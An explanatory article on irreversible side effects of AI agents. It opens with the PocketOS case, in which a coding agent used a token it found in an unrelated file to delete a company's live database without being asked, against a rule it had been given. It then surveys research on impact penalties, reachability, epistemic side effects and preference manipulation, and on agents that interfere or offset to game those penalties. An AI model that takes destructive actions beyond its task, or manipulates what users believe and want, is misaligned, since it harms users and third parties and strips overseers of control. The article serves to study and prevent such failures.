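# Irreversible Side Effects of AI Agents and the Safeguards Against Them

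## What an irreversible side effect is

An irreversible side effect of an AI agent is a change that the agent causes outside its task and that no one able and permitted to act can undo or make up for without unacceptable expense, effort or further harm. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or editing records. Each action begins with a tool call, which is a single request to a program or service to do something. People can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that acts on one may delete a file or send a message before anyone checks. Some changes are harder to notice than a missing file, such as changes in what people know or in what happens to them if they make no choice.

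Since the mid-2010s, machine learning researchers have tried to train agents to avoid changing things outside their task. Software engineers, who dealt with destructive commands long before AI, build backups, undo functions and approval steps around the agent. A deletion in April 2026 involved most of both groups' concerns.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

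The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment, a separate version of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them, when it hit a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details. While looking for a way around the problem, it found an API token, a string of characters that proves to a service that the holder may act, in a file unrelated to the job. It used the token to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and Railway's system required no confirmation.

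Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. He blames Railway for issuing tokens without limits. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that the company did offer narrower tokens, but concedes that it did not make the right choice obvious when users created a token, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

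The backups seemed to go too. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume deletes them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing losses that involve AI, finds that the boundary around the live system was not enforced at two layers: the agent could reach a powerful token from an unrelated file, and one delete call covered both the data and its backups. The newest copy Crane could access was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and on Saturday morning customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

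Railway later recovered the data. It also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as a datacentre failure. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). By then the outage had lasted more than 30 hours. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of its data again. Crane's post, which drew over 6.8 million views, predates the recovery, so anyone who knows the case only from that post will think the loss was permanent.

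When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. That may be right, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, so the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The sequence of events does not depend on the agent's explanation.

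PocketOS was the user, the organisation the agent acted for. The rental firms and their customers were affected people, because the agent's action changed their situation although they had given it no task. Most had presumably never heard of it. *Incident 1469*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses as the harmed parties. It omits the people waiting at the rental counter, who are easy to miss because they were customers of the rental firms rather than of PocketOS.

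The deletion was also a side effect because deleting live data was not part of the task, even though the agent meant to delete a volume.

### Eggs and vases

Much of the research on side effects comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error, and uses its terms "state" and "reward". A state describes the world at one moment, such as where the agent is and whether the vase on the floor is whole. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns a high total.

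*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that has to get from point A to point B as fast as possible, with a vase on the shortest path, and an agent that has to make an omelette. If they simply maximise their reward, the first agent breaks the vase and the second breaks eggs. Both acts are irreversible and physically similar, but the first agent could have walked around the vase with only a small delay, while making an omelette requires breaking eggs. As a first approximation, then, an irreversible effect is acceptable when the task requires it.

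A blanket ban on irreversible acts fails because many useful tasks require them. Krakovna and colleagues consider a rule that the agent must never make it impossible to return to its starting state. The rule would stop the agent from breaking a vase, but it would also stop it from making an omelette, however large the reward. An office agent under the same rule could not send an email or file a tax return.

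Their alternative is to have the agent weigh such changes against its reward. The designer subtracts from the reward an impact penalty that grows the more the agent disturbs its surroundings. Suppose that reaching point B earns 10, each step subtracts 1, the short path takes four steps, and the detour takes six. Without a penalty, the short path is worth 6 and the detour 4, so the agent breaks the vase. With a penalty of 5 for breaking things, the short path is worth only 1, so the agent takes the detour. If the omelette earns 50, the same penalty leaves 45, so the agent still cooks. The method depends on choosing the right penalty, because the agent would still break the vase if the penalty were 1, which leaves the short path worth 5, and would not make the omelette if it were 60.

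It can also be hard to tell needed effects from unneeded ones. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* describes a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles at speed. If every route to the destination has puddles, the car cannot avoid the side effect altogether, and someone has to decide how much delay to accept to keep pedestrians dry. The paper suggests asking the user, though in this example the pedestrians are the ones affected.

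A ban also depends on the agent recognising that an act is irreversible before performing it. In the PocketOS case, if the agent's explanation is accurate, it mistook the volume for disposable test data, so a rule against irreversible acts would have done little to prevent the call.

Listing the forbidden acts does not work well either. The agent quoted a rule it had received, which forbade destructive or irreversible *git* commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code. Crane regards the deletion as a violation of the rule, and it did violate the rule's spirit, but the wording does not mention storage volumes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of simple simulated test worlds, describes the general problem. A person who asks a robot to move a box also wants the vase whole, the furniture unscratched and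 the bystanders unhurt, and no designer can write out the full list.

### Reversible by whom, by when, at what cost

So far "irreversible" has looked like a yes-or-no property. Krakovna and colleagues give a definition that turns it into a scale. They call it reachability, meaning how easily one state of the world can be reached from another. If the agent needs N steps to get from state x to state y, then

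R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γ^N that any course of action achieves,

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. With γ at 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state twenty steps away about 0.12, and a state that the agent can never reach has 0. With γ at exactly 1 the number of steps stops mattering, and R is simply the best available chance of ever getting there.

Requiring an exact return to the starting state would class some harmless actions as irreversible. In one of the gridworld tests, the agent must push a box out of its way. If it pushes the box down into a corner, the box stays there for good. If it pushes the box to the right, it can push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. Strictly speaking, the agent can't return to the starting state in either case, though only the corner push does damage that anyone would care about. For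 practical purposes, it is enough that somebody can return things closely enough to their earlier state (restoration), or take a further action that makes up for the change without restoring that state exactly, such as giving a refund (compensation).

The formula also counts only what the agent itself can do. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a wider definition, in which an effect is reversible if the agent or anyone else can reverse or negate it. A robot that leaves marks on a wall may be unable to repaint it, but a painter can. At PocketOS, neither the agent nor Crane could restore the deleted volume, but Railway could, so the deletion was reversible under the wider definition. In a message quoted in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026), the agent called the deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", and for the agent and Crane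 this was true.

Another Railway customer fared worse. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum from eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume with the same command and asked whether any snapshot survived. A Railway employee answered that the command performs an "immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", and the exchange ends there, with no recovery. Perhaps Railway held no usable offsite copy of that volume, or perhaps nobody looked for one. The definition of "irreversible" refers to people *able and permitted* to act because a backup helps only if someone who can reach it agrees to use it.

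Whether an action can be undone also depends on how it was requested and how much time has passed. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to restore it, using a link sent by email. The same deletion through the programming interface, which agents mostly use, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to both routes, but the option to undo still expires when the window closes.

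The restoration took Railway half an hour once its chief executive was involved. Crane spent a full day trying to repair the loss without Railway, and he expected it to take weeks to clean up the records of new customers who were still in the payment system but no longer in the database. What counts as an "acceptable cost" in the definition is therefore a judgement that depends on who bears it. Engineers who need a firmer standard sort actions into classes by how they can be undone.

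### Severity is a separate question

A side effect's severity is different from its reversibility, and Saisubramanian and colleagues list the two as separate properties in their taxonomy of side effects. Breaking an egg or deleting a scratch file that nobody will open again is irreversible but trivial. The data deleted in the PocketOS incident turned out to be recoverable, but the deletion still disrupted a small company and its customers for a weekend.

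Railway recovered the database, but rental firms had already worked through a Saturday without their records. The recovery could not undo that disruption, so the firms could only be compensated for it. Harm that builds up while people wait for data to be restored is easy to overlook if one checks only whether the data came back.

Treating irreversibility and harm as the same property causes trouble in mathematics too. An obvious way to score an agent's damage is one minus the reachability of the state we want to preserve. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this score reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. After breaking one vase, the agent has no reason to spare the rest. In an office, a safeguard that stops the agent before every irreversible act would interrupt it even when it deletes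 scratch files, while one that allows any deletion of backed-up data would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, because Railway held an offsite backup.

Whether a side effect is acceptable also depends on what is at stake in the task. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) returns to the example of the vase, which an agent may knock over when someone's life depends on it, but it may not knock over an inhabited building. To choose well, an agent would need some idea of what everything around it is worth relative to its goal, including things its reward doesn't cover.

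### Where the problem comes from

Krakovna and colleagues relate the side effects problem to the frame problem, which was described in 1969 by researchers who wanted computers to reason about actions in formal logic. To prove that a person could look up a telephone number and then make the call, the researchers had to add a premise that the person still has a telephone after reading the phone book, because nothing in the logic implied it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that might change, a programmer might have to write 100,000 statements about what stays the same, one for each pairing of an action and a fact. Side effects raise a similar difficulty about what ought to stay the same when an agent acts, and that full list is also far too long to write.

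In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues named the newer problem "avoiding negative side effects" and listed it among five research problems. Their example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They attributed the fault to the objective, because if a designer rewards only the cleaning, an agent that maximises the reward will be indifferent to whether the vase breaks.

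Saisubramanian and colleagues later argued that side effects also occur when the objective is sound but the agent knows too little about its surroundings. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that would not move, because the cars lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds. The PocketOS incident seems to combine both problems. The task included no instruction to value the live database, and the agent also did not know it was deleting that database, if its explanation is true.

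## Working out what an action would change, and for whom

By its own account, the PocketOS agent guessed what its call would delete. A more careful agent would first list what the call would change and whom each change would affect. Suppose a manager tells an agent to tidy a team's shared calendar and file permissions. The agent finds old meetings, duplicate entries, inconsistent privacy settings and accounts unused for months. It could reverse most of its changes with another tool call, so the job seems low-risk at first.

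### Attributes of side effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a side effect by seven attributes: how severe it is, whether it is reversible, whether the agent can avoid it, how often it occurs, whether it is certain, whether the agent can observe it, and whether it blocks the task.

How often a side effect occurs depends on where the agent works. A robot pushing a box across the floor may dirty a rug. This is rare across all homes but routine in a home full of rugs. Closing idle accounts may do no harm in most teams but cause trouble every year in a team with seasonal staff.

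A side effect is deterministic if it always follows from certain conditions, and probabilistic if it only sometimes does. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that occasionally slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall on 20% of the slips. If it slips on one trip in twenty, it scratches the wall on one trip in a hundred, and it has a better than one-in-three chance of finishing a hundred test trips without a scratch. Not seeing a side effect in testing is therefore a poor reason to rule it out.

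An agent can observe an effect without recognising it as a problem. The robot may detect the scratch but not know that people mind scratches. The calendar agent can check a privacy setting it has changed, but it may have no way to see who read the calendar in the meantime.

Effects that block the task are the easiest to find because the agent visibly fails, as the cars in Boston did when they stopped for seagulls. It is harder to find effects that don't interfere with the task. For example, if an agent deletes too much while tidying a calendar, the mistake is easy to miss because the calendar still looks tidy.

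Of the ten methods that Saisubramanian and colleagues compare, eight handle only deterministic effects and six handle only effects the agent can observe. Designers will also miss some effects because people use a system in different places from those where its makers tested it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only once the product had reached Asia.

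None of the seven attributes records who bears the effect. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that estimates effects on others by imagining itself in their position. In its simulated world, the agent can smash large vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. When an empty vat stood in its way, the agent left it whole 99% of the time, against 4% for an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal. When a person was trapped away from the route, the first agent rescued them in nearly every run, and the second never did. However, the first agent could learn what being trapped is like by getting stuck in a vat itself. An office agent has no similar experience of, for example, returning from leave to a closed account, so it needs other ways to find the affected people, such as guest lists, sharing records and access logs.

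### Things destroyed and information disclosed

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) warns that an agent that runs code can corrupt files, alter important settings, and overwrite family photos or work assignments. A list of what an action would destroy has to include anything deleted along with the named object, as the backups seem to have been at PocketOS. An old weekly calendar meeting may hold notes that exist nowhere else, and the person who needs them may no longer be on the guest list.

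Bansal and colleagues add that a shopping agent may leak the user's address or card number. A check for missing data would not detect this, because disclosure leaves every file intact. If half of a team's calendars show only "busy" and the rest show full details, an agent might set them all to full details for consistency. Colleagues could then read that one member has a hospital appointment and that the manager is meeting a lawyer about redundancies. Switching the setting back would stop new readers, but those who had already looked would still know. Someone whose card number leaks can cancel the card and get another, but there is no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

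Before changing access, the agent should list who can read what now and who could read what afterwards. The change would disclose whatever appears only in the second list.

### Changes in what people believe

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) covers disclosure along with other ways of changing what people know. It informally defines an epistemic effect of a sequence of actions as a change that the actions cause in the knowledge or beliefs of a person or machine. The effect is a side effect if the objective does not explicitly specify it. In the paper, knowledge must also be true, so a person can lose knowledge without changing their mind. If someone eats the chocolate cake in the fridge while you are out, you still believe there is cake, but that belief is now false.

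An agent can create a false belief by stating something untrue, by doing something that onlookers misinterpret, or by changing the world without telling anyone. It can also leave people ignorant, for example by moving things to a place they don't know about. Even a true belief can do harm. In one of the paper's examples, Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed during a pandemic that makes it unsafe to visit. His virtual assistant truthfully tells him that it is open, and he goes and catches the disease.

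The usual reward functions depend on the state of the environment and not on what anyone believes, so they miss all of this. Klassen and colleagues add a term that rewards a robot for leaving a human in a good position to act. The robot acts first and the human second. On its last step the robot receives

r′ = α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

and on every earlier step just α₁ · r. Here r is the robot's ordinary reward, s is the state it leaves behind, h is what the human has observed, and V(h, s) is the total reward the human can then expect. E averages over the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants, α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts, and γ discounts the future. The h is what brings beliefs in. With s alone, the formula would describe a human who acts on the true state of the kitchen instead of on what they have seen of it.

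Their test kitchen has utensils in a corner cupboard and dishes in a cupboard on the right. The human cannot see into closed cupboards or watch the robot. After cooking, a robot with the ordinary reward puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. A human who wants a dish looks on the right first and loses 7 points, and a human who never tries a second cupboard fails the task. A robot that assumes the human can see everything puts everything on the right, so a human looking for utensils loses 1 point. With the full formula, the robot loses 4 points by putting everything back where it was, and the human loses nothing. It also walks around a "Wet Floor" sign that it would otherwise knock over, and shuts a cupboard of expired food that the human would otherwise see and eat.

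The result depends on the relative weights of the human's and the robot's points. The robot assumes the human is equally likely to want dishes or utensils, so if it uses the corner cupboard, the human loses 3.5 points on average. Klassen and colleagues weighted the human's points about four times as heavily as the robot's. With equal weights, the robot would have had no reason to give up 4 points to save the human 3.5.

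They also wrote the possible human behaviours by hand. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, a 2022 workshop paper by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, suggests that the robot could instead sample possible human goals and simulate someone pursuing each, provided it knows what the human can observe. A limit that is harder to fix is that the formula has no term for beliefs themselves. It gives the robot no reason to avoid causing a false belief that never reduces the human's reward, and it has trouble representing a human whose goal is simply to find something out. The formula also covers only one human, whereas an office agent affects many, and news that helps one of them may hurt another.

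### Why a correction does not restore what people knew

A correction leaves in place whatever people did before it arrived. Suppose the calendar agent cancels a client call by mistake and the calendar emails every guest. Ten minutes later, a second email says the call is on after all. By then, one guest has given the slot to someone else, and another has told a colleague who won't get the second email. Guests who read both emails know the call is on, but they have also learned that this team's emails can be wrong.

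False reports can spread further when AI systems both write and read the record. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing a report on market sentiment that takes in a fictional story about a company's coming collapse. The agent reports the story as news, and other systems repeat it. Agents may also produce content that looks like several independent sources, or make trades that help a false prediction come true. Withdrawing the original report would not remove the copies, and whoever withdraws it is unlikely to have a list of them.

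Conclusions drawn from the false report would need correcting too. Marchal and colleagues raise a related problem with updating facts. An agent that learns there is a new pope should also revise its beliefs about the Catholic church's views. They also expect agents to reorganise archives and so influence which records people can easily find, which could leave a correction on file but hard to find. They are forecasting all of this and do not measure how often it happens.

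Correcting a false belief can weaken it without removing it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 experimental study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Conspiracy beliefs are deeply held, so a wrong meeting time should be much easier to correct, at least among people the correction reaches.

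### Changed defaults

A default is what applies when someone makes no choice. If the calendar agent makes new meetings visible to the whole company by default, it changes who has to act, even though it deletes nothing and tells nobody anything false. Previously, anyone who wanted company-wide visibility had to propose it and persuade the others. Now the burden falls on people who want the old privacy, who have to notice the change, find out what caused it, find someone with the right to reverse it, and argue against a setting that others may have begun to rely on.

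*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews behavioural research that helps explain why the new setting would tend to stay. People give disproportionate weight to immediate comfort and effort, so they put off tasks that take effort now and bring benefits later, such as objecting to a setting. Once people have chosen something, they also tend to value it more and the rejected option less. This happens mostly when their preference was weak or uncertain to begin with, and few people have strong views about calendar settings. People also persist with a failing course of action once they have invested in it, which a meta-analysis confirms across economic decisions.

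The research on choice and investment is only indirect evidence about defaults, because someone living with a new default may not have chosen or invested in anything. Procrastination applies more directly to defaults because it doesn't require an earlier choice.

The person who objects to a change also does all the work of getting it reversed but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a new setting takes one minute a week from each of 40 people, and getting it reversed takes one person 40 minutes. The team would recover that time in one week, but the person who objected would need 40 weeks, so each person may wait for someone else to object, and the setting stays if they all do.

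Asking people afterwards whether they mind helps, but their answers depend partly on how the question is worded. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers reworded the question "Which path do you prefer?" to steer answers towards one model of how people judge. The new wording instead shifted answers significantly towards a different model.

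### Reading wishes from the state of the world

One promising way for an AI agent to avoid side effects is to infer people's wishes from how they have left things. However, a default that everybody wanted looks the same as one that survives because nobody got round to objecting.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. If Alice has been walking around a room and the fragile vase in the middle is still whole, she has probably been avoiding it. In symbols, the robot looks for the description θ of Alice's preferences that makes the state it finds, s₀, most likely:

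p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum covers every past sequence of events τ that could have ended in s₀. Few of the paths open to an Alice who doesn't care about vases would leave this one intact, so the robot infers that breaking it is bad. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives another example, in which a robot finds a pristine carpet beside a paved path and infers that it too should keep off the carpet.

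In small simulated rooms, the method spared a vase and a moving toy train. It also learned to pick apples after finding two in a basket and to put a fresh battery in the train, both of which simple penalties on change discourage. It failed when the vase stood far from Alice's route, because she would not have broken it whether or not she cared about it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to simulated robots and reproduced a particular skill from a single observed state.

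The sum assumes that Alice's behaviour produced the state. If an earlier AI agent arranged part of it, the robot will attribute that agent's decisions to Alice. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding of the paper. The closest limitation Shah and colleagues discuss is that the method would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because they did not put it there.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a team wants its calendar open to the whole company, and then finds it open. Suppose also that when people choose the setting themselves, the calendar is open 90% of the time if the team wants it open and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If people chose this setting, the agent should now be 90% confident that the team wants it open. If an earlier agent that opens every calendar it tidies had tidied this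 one, the setting is no evidence of what the team wants, and the agent should stay at 50%. If there is a 50% chance that the earlier agent tidied this calendar, the agent should be about 63% confident.

The error would get worse over time. Shah and colleagues point out that the longer a vase has stood unbroken, the stronger the evidence that Alice cares about it. An unwanted default would likewise look more wanted the longer nobody objected to it. If agents logged the settings they changed, later agents could leave those settings out when inferring what people want.

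### Agents that change what people want

An agent can also change the preferences people use to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function depend on a cognitive state that the agent's actions can change. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores later ones +100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, its best plan over three or more steps is to convert him.

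Judging everything by Bob's original preferences doesn't reliably solve the problem. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the system will keep him one and pull him back if his views start to change. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Judging everything by his final preferences gives the system even more freedom to shape them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

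They examine eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious allows only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing. Calendar agents face a mild form of the same problem. If a company scores its agent by how satisfied the team is after six months, the agent can score well because people have grown used to an arrangement they would have refused at the start.

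This leads to a dispute over which changes of mind should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow "legitimate" changes because failing to do so will reduce users' trust in it, while randomness in people's answers calls for training methods that tolerate noise. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. Both positions require a definition of legitimate influence, and Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that mathematics can supply one. They show that the same influence seems desirable if Bob's case keeps its structure but the system is a teaching assistant, which is supposed to change its students.

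### Small changes that add up

A list that covers one tool call at a time misses the combined effect of many agents making the same call. Suppose three folders each hold a copy of a contract, and three agents tidy one folder each at the same moment. Each agent finds the two other copies and deletes its own as a duplicate. Each agent's check indicates that its deletion is reversible, but the three deletions together remove every copy.

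The time needed to undo changes also adds up. If restoring one setting takes five minutes, nobody would call the change irreversible. Restoring 2,000 takes about 167 hours, and a small company may decide to keep the new settings. Saisubramanian and colleagues note more generally that design decisions that look harmless in early tests can matter a great deal once many people use the system.

Tomašev and colleagues model the same kind of build-up in people's values. Everyone in their simulated population has a personal assistant. At each step the assistant moves its picture of the user's values a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values, and its influence pulls the user a fraction α of the way back towards that picture. The user also learns from experience, which closes a fraction w of the gap between their values and those that would suit their circumstances. If circumstances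 shift by v at every step and everyone changes alike, it follows from these rules that users settle at a distance behind of

(v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

Without the assistant, the distance would be v / w. With α at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, it is three times as large, even though each pull covers only a tenth of the way back to the assistant's picture. Users in the model keep relying on an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even when both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues vary α across their simulations rather than estimating it from real users, so the model shows how lock-in could arise but doesn't estimate its likelihood. It suggests that limiting each single influence is not enough unless the running total is also limited.

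### The shared calendar, worked through

Suppose the calendar agent has drawn up a plan that nobody has approved yet. The table lists how each step would affect people.

| Planned step and its effect | Who bears it | When they would notice | What objecting would then cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a weekly meeting that nobody has attended for three months, along with its notes | A colleague who needs a decision recorded there | At the next quarterly review | Rebuilding the notes from memory and old emails, if the calendar's bin has emptied |
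| Show full details of every entry | The member with the hospital appointment | When a colleague mentions it, or never | Drawing more attention to the appointment, with no way to make anyone forget it |
| Merge two client calls that look like duplicates, which sends a cancellation | The client | At once, if they read the email | Writing to the team to ask what happened, and perhaps losing the slot |
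| Close accounts idle for 90 days | A member on parental leave | On the first day back | Asking an administrator for access they already had, and losing working time until it arrives |
| Accept meeting invitations automatically | Part-time staff above all | Over several weeks, as their days fill up | Arguing against colleagues who now book meetings that way |
| Move shared files into new folders | Everyone who uses the files | The next time they look for one | A few minutes of searching, which is less trouble than complaining |

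The manager who gave the order would bear little of this and would see a tidier calendar. The agent could fill in much of the table before acting by comparing current guest lists and access rights with what they would be after each step, and by checking which idle accounts belong to people on leave. It could not tell from the settings alone why the hospital appointment matters, so it would have to read the entry or ask its owner.

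The third column matters as much as the second, because an undo window like Railway's may close before anyone notices the change. If the calendar keeps deleted entries for 30 days, the client can object in time, but the colleague who looks for the notes at the quarterly review will probably be too late.

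## Choosing what to compare the outcome with

We judge what an agent changed by comparing the world with a baseline, which is another state the world was in or could have been in. Once Railway recovered PocketOS's data, PocketOS had lost nothing compared with the database just before the deletion, but the rental firms had still lost a Saturday compared with a world in which the agent never ran.

Definitions of harm also depend on a baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a definition under which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This definition doesn't specify what would have happened without the decision, and whether the decision counts as harmful can depend on that.

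### The penalised reward

Krakovna and colleagues write an agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action the agent takes, and r(sₜ, aₜ) is the ordinary reward for the task. The action leads to the state sₜ₊₁. The baseline is s′ₜ₊₁, d measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β sets how heavily that departure counts against the task reward. In the earlier vase example, β · d was 5 for breaking the vase. Designers usually fix β in advance, though the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it while the agent runs. The choice of baseline determines which differences count as the agent's doing, whatever the value of β.

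Researchers mainly discuss three baselines. The starting state is the world as the agent found it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it started. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action.

Suppose the calendar agent starts work at nine. A colleague books a room at ten, the agent cancels a meeting at half past ten, and it renames a folder at eleven. All three events are differences from the starting state. Only the cancellation and the new folder name are differences from inaction, and only the new folder name is a difference from stepwise inaction.

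### Interference

The starting state is the easiest baseline to use because the agent only has to record it. It works well when only the agent changes the environment. When other people act too, the agent is also penalized for the changes they make, and it can reduce the penalty by stopping them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

They tested for it in a grid world called Sushi. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and getting there takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the dish from the belt on the way. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 rounds with each combination of baseline and measure of departure, and kept the best of eight values of β. They averaged the results over 20 runs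 and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the two measures that are sensitive to the size of a change. Relative reachability is based on how many states become harder to reach, and attainable utility is based on how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals changes. The agents took the sushi off the belt because once the person has eaten it, no state that contains the sushi can be reached. Taking it required no extra steps, so any positive penalty could be enough to make the agent do so, and lowering β would not have helped. With inaction or stepwise inaction as the baseline, agents using the same measures scored close to 1.

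A cruder measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the starting state, caused no interference. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna called this an artefact of the grid world, where the agent can never return to the exact starting state and so gets the same penalty whatever it does. In an office, an agent with the starting-state baseline might restore a file that a colleague had deleted on purpose.

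*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a test that a designer can apply. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the side-effect term left, it could do better than by following the baseline. The paper's method rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible later tasks. Without a baseline, the agent interfered with the sushi in every round. With a baseline, the method counted only tasks that would still have been possible had the agent done nothing, and the agent never interfered. A neural-network approximation, which could scale to larger worlds, interfered 0.64 times a round without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. Adding the baseline made no difference in the tests for other side effects.

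### Offsetting

The inaction baseline creates a different bad incentive, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated in a grid world called Vase. This time the belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the round continues until step 20. Some agents with the inaction baseline rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. The researchers call this offsetting.

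This happens because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Suppose the agent would need three steps to break the vase. With γ at 0.99, the reachability of the baseline is 0.99³, or about 0.97, so the cruder measure gives a penalty of about 0.03 at every remaining step. That is tiny beside a reward of 50, but the agent has already collected the reward and loses nothing by breaking the vase to avoid the penalty.

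Agents scored 0 in this way under both the cruder measure and relative reachability when γ was 0.99. When γ was 1 and the penalty covered only losses of reachability, they left the vase off the belt. Taking it off then incurs no penalty, because the agent could always put it back, so there is nothing to offset. Agents with the starting-state or stepwise baseline also did well.

Krakovna has since become less attached to this test. She told AXRP that in her first version the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. She now attributes much of the problem to the reward, which the agent gets for rescuing the vase rather than for the vase staying whole.

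### Delayed effects

Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to offset. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the next step's baseline also has the vase off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Tong and colleagues chose this baseline for their 2025 agent because it penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction.

This baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the baseline one step later already includes the falling vase. The vase then breaks in both the actual world and the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

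The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing more. The designer compares a rollout from the state after the action with one from the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped it. The vase breaks in the first simulation and survives in the second, so the agent is penalized when it lets go. An earlier method by Alexander Turner and colleagues compared the simulations at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving the step k moves ahead a weight of (1 − γ) · γᵏ. A lasting difference that appears after n moves therefore gets γⁿ of the weight it would get if it appeared immediately. With γ at 0.99, a vase that breaks after two moves gets 98% of that weight, and one that breaks after a hundred gets about 37%.

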